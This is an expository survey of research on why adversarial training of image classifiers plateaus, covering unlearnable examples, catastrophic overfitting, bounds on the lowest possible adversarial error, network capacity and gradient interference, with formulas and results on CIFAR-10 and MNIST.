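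Only $D_x$ depends on the image. About half of the units are active on any given input, so each gradient is roughly $W^\top a$ with half of its terms removed, and all the gradients point in much the same direction. To check this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compute the inner product of $W^\top a$ with the gradient. In a simplified case where $D_x$ is random, the inner product averages 1/2, and its variance is about $5/(4m) + 1/d$ for $m$ hidden units and $d$ input values. With 1,000 hidden units and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the average is more than twelve standard deviations above zero. Nearly every perturbation therefore points along $-W^\top a$ for label $+1$ and along $W^\top a$ for label $-1$, so a classifier can determine the label from the perturbation's direction.

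The full proof handles the real $D_x$, which depends on $W$. A second theorem covers very wide networks after training, because training barely changes their weights. Both theorems apply to the perturbations. For whole adversarial images, the guarantee requires each image to have far more input values than there are training images. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, does not meet this condition.

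The effect also occurs in practice, well outside the conditions the theory covers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a very small learning rate, to keep it near its starting weights, and attacked it with FGSM every ten epochs. A linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly throughout training, although it could not fit the clean images well. It also classified perturbations of test images well. With a normal learning rate, the linear classifier fitted the perturbations imperfectly but still better than the clean images, and a two-layer network fitted them perfectly. The number of PGD steps made little difference. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made against an adversarially trained network were even easier to separate than those against a standard one.

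Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that this may interfere with adversarial training, because the network may learn to use the perturbation as a shortcut to the correct label and neglect the picture. Their experiments do not test this directly, because they fit classifiers to perturbations made against a frozen network, whereas in adversarial training the perturbations change as the weights change. The results do show that adversarial perturbations are regular enough for a network to learn.

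### Unlearnable examples

Nakkiran pointed out that an attacker could use the shifted-label experiment to sabotage a training set. Suppose an attacker perturbs every dog image towards "frog" but leaves the label "dog" in place. A network trained on these images learns that the frog pattern means "dog", and then classifies real frogs as dogs. Nakkiran inferred from the original 43.7% result that this attack could make a network give the wrong, shifted label to 43.7% of clean test images, even though all the training labels would be correct and the changes to the images would be too small to see.

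Researchers call images like these unlearnable examples. They are usually made to protect data from unauthorized use. People can perturb their photographs before posting them online, so that a company that trains on them without permission gets a poor classifier. Networks fit unlearnable examples easily but then perform poorly on clean images, so the name can cause confusion with adversarial examples that are hard to fit.

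*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main recipes for choosing perturbations as opposites. One raises the training loss, as an adversarial attack does, to stop the network from finding useful patterns. The other lowers the loss on each image's correct label, which makes the images easy to fit, so that the network fits patterns that don't generalise.

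*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The network's accuracy on clean test images was 94.45% after training on clean images and 94.11% after training on images with random noise. Accuracy fell to 24.17% with a well-known method that lowers the loss, to 11.21% with adversarial perturbations, and to 9.95%, no better than guessing, with Zhu and colleagues' own method.

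The usual explanation is that the perturbations act as linear shortcuts, as the work on separability would suggest. Zhu and colleagues raise two objections. First, a linear classifier trained on unlearnable examples still classifies over 30% of clean test images correctly, while a deep network's accuracy can drop to 10%. If linear shortcuts were the full explanation, the linear classifier's accuracy should fall at least as much. Second, some effective methods do not produce linearly separable perturbations. One is the method that uses adversarial perturbations, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that such perturbations are easier to separate than clean images.

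Zhu and colleagues propose a different measure, the mutual information between a network's internal features on clean images and on perturbed ones. It is high when the features of one version of an image reveal a lot about those of the other. Across the methods they tested, larger drops in mutual information tended to go with larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. There were exceptions, such as one method that lowered mutual information to 0.5622 and accuracy to 17.41%, while another lowered mutual information only to 0.6094 but accuracy to 11.25%. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, although several estimators gave the same general trend.

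Adding clean images to the training set restores most of the lost accuracy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that a network trained only on existing unlearnable examples can score 20.50% on CIFAR-10, but that accuracy rises to 92.51% when half of the training images are clean. Training on the clean half alone gives 91.16%, so the unlearnable half helped slightly. This suggests that the perturbations kept the network from learning the useful content of the images but did not destroy that content.

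Their own method lowers accuracy on the mixed set to 69.68%. It perturbs images so that the classes overlap, which raises an estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on new data from the same source. These images are inherently harder to classify, although a large network could still memorise a finite set of them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks can also fit adversarial examples that change at every training step, if the attack is weak enough. This happens in fast adversarial training, which saves computation by replacing the several steps of PGD with one step of FGSM. At first, the network becomes fairly robust to PGD as well. Then catastrophic overfitting can set in, often within a single epoch, and accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

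Whether FGSM works depends on how straight the loss is around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure this with gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way across the whole region. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image says almost nothing about the gradient a short distance away.

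They followed these quantities on test images while a ResNet-18 trained against FGSM on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. The collapse went through these stages:

1. Alignment was 0.85 before training began. The usual random starting weights make the loss nearly straight around each image, so FGSM starts out as a good attack.
2. For about 23 epochs, FGSM found almost the worst perturbation. The loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than the loss under FGSM.
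3. Within one epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss surface had bent so sharply that the FGSM step no longer led anywhere harmful.
4. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero.

After that, training still produces FGSM images, but the network misclassifies them about as rarely as clean ones, and minimizing the loss does not make the network robust again.

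*SORA* describes how, a few updates before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around both the clean image and its FGSM version, and a pocket of high loss forms between them. After the collapse, the network has fitted examples at one particular distance from the image but not those closer to it. A network trained at 8/255 may resist an FGSM step of 6/255 yet fail against a step of 2/255, which lands in the pocket. PGD takes small steps, so it finds the pocket easily.

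Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about where it had been before the collapse. They could not find such filters in deep networks.

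### The collapse at close range

Most training logs record measurements once per epoch, too rarely to show how the collapse begins. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed anywhere near a harmful perturbation.

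Finer measurements gave some warning of the collapse, as the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack did not show the collapse at all, and instead rose to 86%. Images that the network had classified correctly by a small margin tended to fail first, and images failed in a broadly similar order in a second, independently trained network.

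Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Pan then measured the training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy disappeared. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

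The 7.5% change may be larger than it looks, because Pan's setup uses label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to be less than fully confident in the correct class. At the strength used, the loss cannot fall below roughly 1.5, and a network that guesses has a loss of 2.3, so a 7.5% change is a larger share of the possible range than it would be with ordinary cross-entropy. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded also suggests that a network can improve against the attack it trains on when it collapses.

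Pan used this finding to develop a remedy that resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In four CIFAR-10 runs with a modified loss, this prevented every collapse and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, although four runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

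### Which side fails to fit

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that catastrophic overfitting is a failure of the attack, the inner of the two optimisations in adversarial training. The network fits the examples it receives extremely well, but the attack stops finding high-loss points that still exist within the budget.

If they are right, anything that keeps FGSM accurate should prevent the collapse, and their experiments support this. Researchers had earlier tried starting FGSM from a random point within the budget, and thought this worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to use only the corners of the budget, where every pixel moves by the full amount, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety did not explain the benefit. A random start also makes the average perturbation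 shorter, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Cutting the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start worked almost as well (45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start, both with early stopping). Neither is a full solution. With the recommended step size, random starts worked up to a budget of 9/255 and failed completely at 10/255.

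Their more direct remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when gradient alignment falls. The network then can't lower its loss by bending the loss surface around each image, so FGSM remains a useful attack. They saw no collapse on CIFAR-10 at any budget up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. Robust accuracy came close to that of PGD training, but GradAlign takes about three times as long to train as plain FGSM. Robust accuracy on test images still slipped a little in longer runs, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion treated robust overfitting as a separate problem.

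## Whether any network can fit every perturbed example

A network can fit a saved adversarial image by classifying one point near the original photograph correctly, but its adversarial loss reaches zero only if it correctly classifies every point within the perturbation budget around every training image. Perhaps no classifier can do that, and the adversarial loss levels off because it has reached its lowest possible value. This could happen if the regions within budget around images of different classes overlapped, if attacks changed what the images show, or if the networks were too small.

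### Overlapping budgets

Suppose a photograph of a bird and a photograph of a ship are so alike that some third image lies within the perturbation budget of both. An attacker can turn either photograph into this third image. The classifier gives only one answer for the third image, so under this attack it gets at least one of the two photographs wrong. If it gives each class a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 on both, and no other probabilities give a lower average loss.

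Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, calculate how much error such conflicts cause over a whole dataset. They treat each image as a node in a graph and draw an edge between two images of different classes if both can be perturbed into the same image within the budget. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, this happens when the images are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If three or more images from different classes can all be perturbed into the same image, the graph needs a hyperedge, which is an edge that joins more than two nodes. This happens when the smallest sphere that contains all the images has a radius of at most $\varepsilon$.

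Let $q_i$ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the correct class of image $i$ anywhere within the budget. At a shared point, the probabilities of the different classes add up to at most 1. The lowest possible adversarial error over $n$ images is therefore

$$L^* = 1 - \max_{q \ge 0} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in e} q_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every edge or hyperedge } e,$$

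where each $q_i$ is also at most 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly. Dai and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves every set of values $q_i$ that meets the constraints. No network of any size can do better than $L^*$, and some function reaches it.

For example, suppose three images from three different classes are each a distance of 10 apart, and each can be perturbed to any point within the budget. If the budget is below 5, the regions around the images don't overlap and the lowest possible error is zero. Between 5 and about 5.8, each pair of regions overlaps, but no point belongs to all three. The best classifier then gives each image's correct class a probability of 0.5, so the error is 1/2. Above 5.8, all three regions share a point and the error is 2/3, which is no better than guessing.

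With ten classes, there are too many groups to compute $L^*$ exactly in practice. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with triples, and it did not finish within a day with groups of four. Leaving out larger groups removes constraints, so the result is a lower bound on $L^*$. Dai and colleagues also compute an upper bound, and the two are nearly equal at small budgets, so the larger groups seem to matter little there. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million groups of four, and including them did not change the lower bound.

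### The lowest possible error and the error that training reaches

Conflicts do become common at large enough budgets. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, with 1,000 training images of each, the lowest possible error is 0.2% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, 8.8% at 3 and 40.8% at 4.

But training falls well short of the optimum even where there are few or no conflicts. Dai and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, birds and ships, and measured its error on the training data under a strong form of PGD. At a perturbation budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, they could not get the error much below 60%, while guessing would give 67%.

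They also compared their bounds for all ten classes with the best certified models, which have a proven limit on the damage any attack within the budget can do.

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ budget | Lowest possible error | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | about 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | about 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

This second comparison is looser. The certified results come from a leaderboard, and such leaderboards normally use test images, but the bounds are for training images. A proof can also overstate the damage a real attack would do.

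Dai and colleagues tested whether conflicting images hold training back on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3 by dropping every image that even the best classifier could not get right with certainty. The error over the full training set rose from 57% to 64%. Larger networks reduced the training loss at a budget of 1 but made almost no difference at larger budgets. They leave open whether the gap comes from what the networks can represent or from how training searches for a solution.

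All these budgets are at least twice the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour in another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so a typical image has no conflict until the budget reaches 4 or 5.

### How far apart the classes are

Most adversarial training uses $\ell_\infty$ budgets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class. The allowed perturbations of two such images can overlap only if this distance is at most twice the budget. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class version of ImageNet.

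| Dataset | Budget in their experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Budget at which the first overlap occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes differ by about 54 of the 255 steps in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each image by up to 8 steps can reduce that difference by only 16, by moving both images toward each other. The MNIST classes also remain separate, even at the perturbation budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

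A few images are exceptions. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated pictures labelled both cat and dog. No classifier can fit both copies of such an image, even with a perturbation budget of zero. Yang and colleagues left these images out of the table, along with a few very noisy ones. In SVHN, they removed three of 73,257 images.

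Because the classes are separate, a perfect fit exists. A rule that gives any image the label of the nearest training image always labels attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because each is at most 8 steps from its original and at least 46 steps from every training image of another class. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if all examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a function built from the distances to each class is right everywhere within $r$ of the data. Near the data, this function's output changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance.

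In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the adversarial loss cannot reach zero. Yang and colleagues point out that the example's classes overlap, because its strong coordinate is sometimes wrong and its weak ones have unbounded noise. They found no such overlap in the curated image datasets they measured.

Real networks can come close to a perfect fit too. Yang and colleagues included the CIFAR-10 test images in a Wide ResNet's training data, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Their ordinary adversarial training run, without those images, reached 43.5% robust accuracy on the test set under ten steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy on the training images was 49.9 points higher, or about 93%.

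### Attacked images that people also misread

Even if no two images in a dataset conflict, an attack might make a picture of a horse look like a dog. The label "horse" would then be wrong, although no dog photograph in the dataset lies nearby.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for such images after training the network that reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the correct class or one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest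 showed no clear object.

If people would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be about 90%. This is close to the plateau that the same researchers' scaling law predicts. For perfectly realistic training images, one version of the law gives the test loss of a network with $N$ weights trained on $D$ images as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

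The loss is the TRADES objective with a penalty weight of 5. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but the last does not. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy.

The agreement is suggestive, but the human study was small, and all three participants were on the research team. They also made mistakes on the unattacked images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The constant 0.48 comes from fitting a curve to results from one family of networks and one training method, so it may reflect limits of the method as well as the images.

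If the human judgements are correct, invalid images account for about 28% of the network's failures. Excluding these images would raise its robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Those are test images, and the adversarial loss during training depends on the training images. Bartoldson and colleagues give one example of an ordinary ten-step training attack that made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. They also cite a finding that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. If so, invalid images should become more common as adversarial training progresses. A large network could still fit them, since nothing else in the training set contradicts their labels, but it would have to memorise individual cases, such as that this dog-like picture is labelled a horse.

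### How large a network must be

In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, small networks stalled during training and gave every image the same label. This suggests that robustness takes extra capacity, meaning a greater ability to represent complicated functions. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because these networks may have been able to represent a better solution that training failed to find.

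Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that the extra capacity is sometimes necessary. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Some networks can fit any $n$ points with a VC dimension of order $n \log n$. But fitting any $n$ points in $d$ dimensions robustly requires a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, if the regions of allowed perturbations around the points can be arbitrarily close to touching.

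The factor $d$ comes from the geometry of the decision boundary. Where two balls with different labels almost touch, the boundary must pass between them, so it is nearly flat there. Tilting the pair of balls tilts the boundary, and flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions can split $d$ points in every possible way. A family that can fit any arrangement of balls must therefore be able to assign any labels to about $d$ points near each pair.

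CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million and $n \log n$ is about half a million. But a network's VC dimension can grow as fast as the square of its number of weights, so the bound requires only about 12,000 weights, ignoring constant factors. The smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study has 6 million weights.

The network size required also depends on the ratio $\rho$ of the perturbation budget to half the smallest distance between examples of different classes. At $\rho = 1$, the perturbation regions around the closest such examples touch. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows that when $\rho$ is extremely small, robust fitting takes no more weights than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. The number of weights needed grows with $\rho$, and for some datasets the first hidden layer must have at least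 $\rho^2 \min(n-1, d)$ units.

Based on Yang and colleagues' measurements, $\rho$ is about 0.29 for CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. A worst-case dataset of the same size and dimension would then need a first layer of only about 260 units. The number of weights known to be enough for every dataset is far higher, on the order of $nd^2\rho^4$ for larger $\rho$ under an $\ell_2$ budget.

A network with enough capacity to fit every perturbed example may still not learn to do so in training. Gao and colleagues prove that adversarial training brings the loss under the training attack close to zero in sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The proof assumes that a robust solution exists close to the starting weights, and the required width can grow exponentially with the input dimension. For deeper networks, they show only that training gets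 close to the best loss available near the starting weights, and *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that this loss could be large.

### Networks that provably fit CIFAR-10

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives more direct evidence on capacity through an experiment with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never moves further than their input in Euclidean distance. If an attacker moves an image by $\varepsilon$, the gap between any two class scores shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. An image whose correct class leads by more than this is safe from every attack within the budget. The accuracy figure therefore comes from a proof and can't be inflated by testing with weak attacks.

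Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network and an eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, fifteen times as many as Rice and colleagues used in their main run. They turned off data augmentation, the random crops, flips and blanked-out patches that normally vary the images between epochs. Both networks fitted the training images robustly but did much worse on test images. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, twice the usual size.

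The experiment shows that networks of practical size can represent such a fit and that gradient descent can reach it under some conditions. It does not show that ordinary adversarial training would find one, because these networks were trained on clean images and their robustness came from the constraint on their layers and from a loss that favors scoring the correct class well above the others.

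Augmentation seems to make robust fitting much harder. Prach and Lampert reduced each CIFAR-10 image to the 16 directions in which the images vary most. A 1-Lipschitz convolutional network then reached a certified accuracy, for perturbations of size up to 36/255, of 97% on the training images without augmentation and 64% with it. Most adversarial training uses augmentation, so some of the remaining loss in those runs may come from having to fit a much larger set of varied images.

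They also found a case where the data do rule out a robust fit. When they kept only the last 1,024 of the 3,072 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variation, an ordinary network still fitted 99% of the training images. But the 1-Lipschitz network had 0% certified accuracy, because the remaining differences between images were too small.

### Robustness on new images

Robustly fitting a training set is much easier than representing a classifier that is also robust on new data. Prach and Lampert construct a family of problems that shows how large the difference can be. Each input has $d-1$ coordinates that are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary function $\phi$ of these coordinates determines the label. The last coordinate equals the label times a tiny number $\delta$.

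A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is always right on clean data. But an attacker with a budget of $\delta$ can set that coordinate to zero, and a classifier must then compute $\phi$ from the other coordinates. A perfectly robust classifier exists, since those coordinates determine the label and are too large for the attacker to reverse. However, $\phi$ has no pattern, so a network can learn its value only for the combinations in its training examples.

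With $d = 23$, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can do better than chance on average on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%. A network could still fit all 50,000 training examples robustly by memorising them.

The same construction shows that the number of weights needed can grow exponentially in $d$. To be robust for every possible $\phi$, a network architecture must be able to label all $2^{d-1}$ combinations in every possible way, so its VC dimension must be at least $2^{d-1}$. Since the VC dimension grows at most with the square of the number of weights, the architecture needs at least on the order of $2^{(d-1)/2}$ weights. By contrast, on the order of $nd^2$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit $n$ separated examples robustly.

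Separation between classes therefore guarantees little about new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class but even further from the examples of its own class. The nearest-neighbour rule, which fits the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly under attack, would misclassify such an image even without an attack.

### Where impossibility explains the plateau

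No training method can remove the adversarial loss that comes from contradictory labels or from perturbation budgets so large that the classes overlap. Very small networks may also be unable to fit every perturbed example. In runs on hundreds of millions of generated images, images that no longer match their labels could contribute to the plateau, because a network that sees each image only once or twice has little chance to memorise the wrong labels.

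No two of the original CIFAR-10 training images conflict at 8/255, and a Wide ResNet trained on attacked versions of these images can classify nearly all of them correctly. Impossibility therefore does not explain the plateau when a large network trains on the original images for many epochs at this budget. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network still got 7% of training images wrong under attack. Those errors must have another cause, such as augmentation or the way gradient descent searches for a solution.

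## How training on one example changes the loss on another

A network uses the same weights for all its training examples, so a training step that lowers the loss on one image also changes the loss on the others. Gradient interference occurs when the step raises the loss on another image. If attacks make interference worse, a network could be slow to fit adversarial examples even though it is large enough to fit them and no two of them conflict.

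### The first-order rule

Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$ be the weight gradient on example $i$. A gradient-descent step of size $\eta$ on that example moves the weights by $-\eta g_i$. If the step is small, the loss on example $j$ changes by

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

The step always lowers the loss on example $i$, by $\eta\|g_i\|^2$. It also lowers the loss on example $j$ when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their inner product positive, and raises it when they point in opposing directions. A step on a whole batch adds up the gradients, so the change in $L_j$ is a sum with one term for each example in the batch, including $j$.

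Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this kind of influence into parts that are easier to interpret. The split is simplest with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a network with a single output $f(x)$. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the weight gradient as $-\sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)\,y\,x$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. In a network, $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ takes the place of $x$, and the inner product becomes

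$$g_i \cdot g_j = y_i y_j\; \sigma(-m_i)\,\sigma(-m_j)\; K(x_i, x_j), \qquad K(x_i, x_j) = \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

Here $m_i = y_i f(x_i)$ is the margin, and $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a step on one input moves the output on another, without including the labels or the loss. Two examples interfere if their kernel is positive and their labels differ, or if it is negative and their labels agree. An example the network already fits well has little effect on the others, because its $\sigma(-m_i)$ is close to zero.

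An attack changes both the probabilities and the kernel. In the eleven-coordinate example, it lowered the margin from 2 to −0.2, which raised the probability of the wrong class from 0.12 to 0.55. If this happened to two examples and their kernel stayed the same, their effect on each other would become 21 times as strong. But each example's effect on its own loss would grow by the same factor, so the ratio of the two effects depends on the kernel.

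### Two points that nearly cancel

Take a linear classifier $f(x) = w\cdot x$ and two training examples, $(1, 0.1)$ labelled $+1$ and $(1, -0.1)$ labelled $-1$. Only the second coordinate tells them apart. Near zero weights, the classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so the gradients are

$$g_1 = -\tfrac12(1, 0.1) = (-0.5, -0.05), \qquad g_2 = \tfrac12(1, -0.1) = (0.5, -0.05).$$

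A step on the first example alone lowers its loss by $0.2525\eta$ and raises the loss on the second by $0.2475\eta$. In a step on both examples, the large first entries of the two gradients cancel, and each loss falls by only $0.005\eta$.

An attacker now shifts each point's second coordinate towards the other class. The table shows how a joint step then changes the loss on each point.

| Shift | Effect of the point's own gradient | Effect of the other point's gradient | Total change in loss |
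|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2525η | +0.2475η | −0.005η |
| 0.05 | −0.250625η | +0.249375η | −0.00125η |
| 0.09 | −0.250025η | +0.249975η | −0.00005η |
| 0.1 | −0.25η | +0.25η | 0 |

Each adversarial example is almost as easy to fit by itself as its clean version, but at a shift of 0.09, fitting the adversarial examples together takes a hundred times as long as fitting the clean ones together.

The slowdown continues for the rest of training. If $a$ is what remains of the second coordinate after the attack, both margins grow by about $2a^2\eta\,\sigma(-m)$ per step. The loss follows the same curve for any $a$ above zero, stretched in time in proportion to $1/a^2$. With a learning rate of 1, the clean loss takes about 540 steps to fall to 0.1, while the adversarial loss takes about 54,000.

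At a shift of 0.1, the two points coincide at $(1, 0)$ with opposite labels. The adversarial loss then stays at $\log 2 = 0.693$, however long training runs. The clean loss can still go to zero, because the second weight can grow without limit.

Interference is only part of the reason for the slowdown. The underlying cause is that the attack shrinks the difference between the points. Subtracting the average of the two points from each leaves $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1)$, whose gradients are identical, so each example now helps the other. But a joint step still lowers each loss by $0.005\eta$, and the attack still slows training a hundredfold.

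The shared coordinate limits how much a larger learning rate can make up for the small gradients. Near zero weights, gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 4, because any error in the first weight then grows at every step. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which removes some of what their inputs have in common, so the hundredfold figure is not an estimate for real networks.

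### Stiffness and influence functions

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measured how well the gradients of different examples align in real networks. They define stiffness as either the average sign of $g_i \cdot g_j$ or the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They trained networks to various stages, froze the weights, and compared gradients over a fixed set of images, usually about 500.

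When a small convolutional network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, a step on one image at first reduced the loss only on images of the same class. As training continued, stiffness between classes also rose. Both kinds of stiffness fell towards zero once the network began to overfit, so a step on one image no longer consistently reduced the loss even on others of its class. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 showed higher stiffness between related classes, although its training labels did not indicate which classes were related.

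Training on an image of one class therefore doesn't always raise the loss on images of other classes. A step that improves a shared feature, such as an edge detector, can lower the loss on several classes at once. Fort and colleagues used only clean images, so their results don't show whether this also happens with adversarial examples.

Influence functions answer a different question: how would the loss on example $j$ change if training gave example $i$ slightly more weight and ran to its end again? Koh and Liang's formula for this change, per unit of extra weight, is

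$$-\,g_j^\top H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples resist a change in the weights. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, but Koh and Liang found the approximation useful for a small convolutional network too.

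They also showed how the plain inner product can mislead, using a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 seemed to do harm, because pixel values are never negative and so no two images have a negative inner product. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

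The shared coordinate in the two-point example has the same effect. When the interaction between the two points is calculated using the Hessian at zero weights, it is exactly zero for any shift below 0.1. An optimiser that rescales each direction by its curvature would therefore remove some of the interference found with raw gradients. At a shift of 0.1 the points coincide, so no optimiser could help.

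### A hard example between its neighbours and its label

Ren demonstrates the effect of a single training step on MNIST, using a large learning rate to make the effect visible. After a step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability of "4" to a similar-looking image of a 9. The step barely changed the network's prediction for an image of a 0.

Ren then adds up such effects over many steps, in what the thesis calls force analysis. Over one pass through the data, the loss on example $j$ changes by roughly

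$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\Big(\|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} g_i \cdot g_j\Big).$$

The first term is the effect of example $j$'s own label, and the sum is the effect of all the other examples. Most of the sum comes from $j$'s neighbours, the examples that have a large kernel value with it. These are often images that look similar to $j$.

Ren trained a four-layer network on artificial data from three clusters, one for each class, to see how these pulls change over time. The network's predictions for easy points moved straight to the correct label. Its prediction for a hard point, which lay near the centre of the wrong cluster, followed a zigzag path, first moving towards the neighbours' class and later turning towards the point's own label. At the start, the network fits every example about equally badly, so the combined pull of several neighbours is stronger than the pull of the point's own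 label. Once the network has fitted the neighbours, their gradients shrink and the point's own label has the stronger pull.

Suppose a hard point has ten neighbours with the opposite label, and its kernel value with each is half its kernel value with itself. If every margin is zero, the point's own label pulls with a strength of 0.5 and the neighbours pull the other way with a combined strength of $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. Later, the neighbours may each have a margin of 3 and the hard point a margin of −3. The point's own label then pulls with a strength of 0.95, and the neighbours pull with a combined strength of 0.24.

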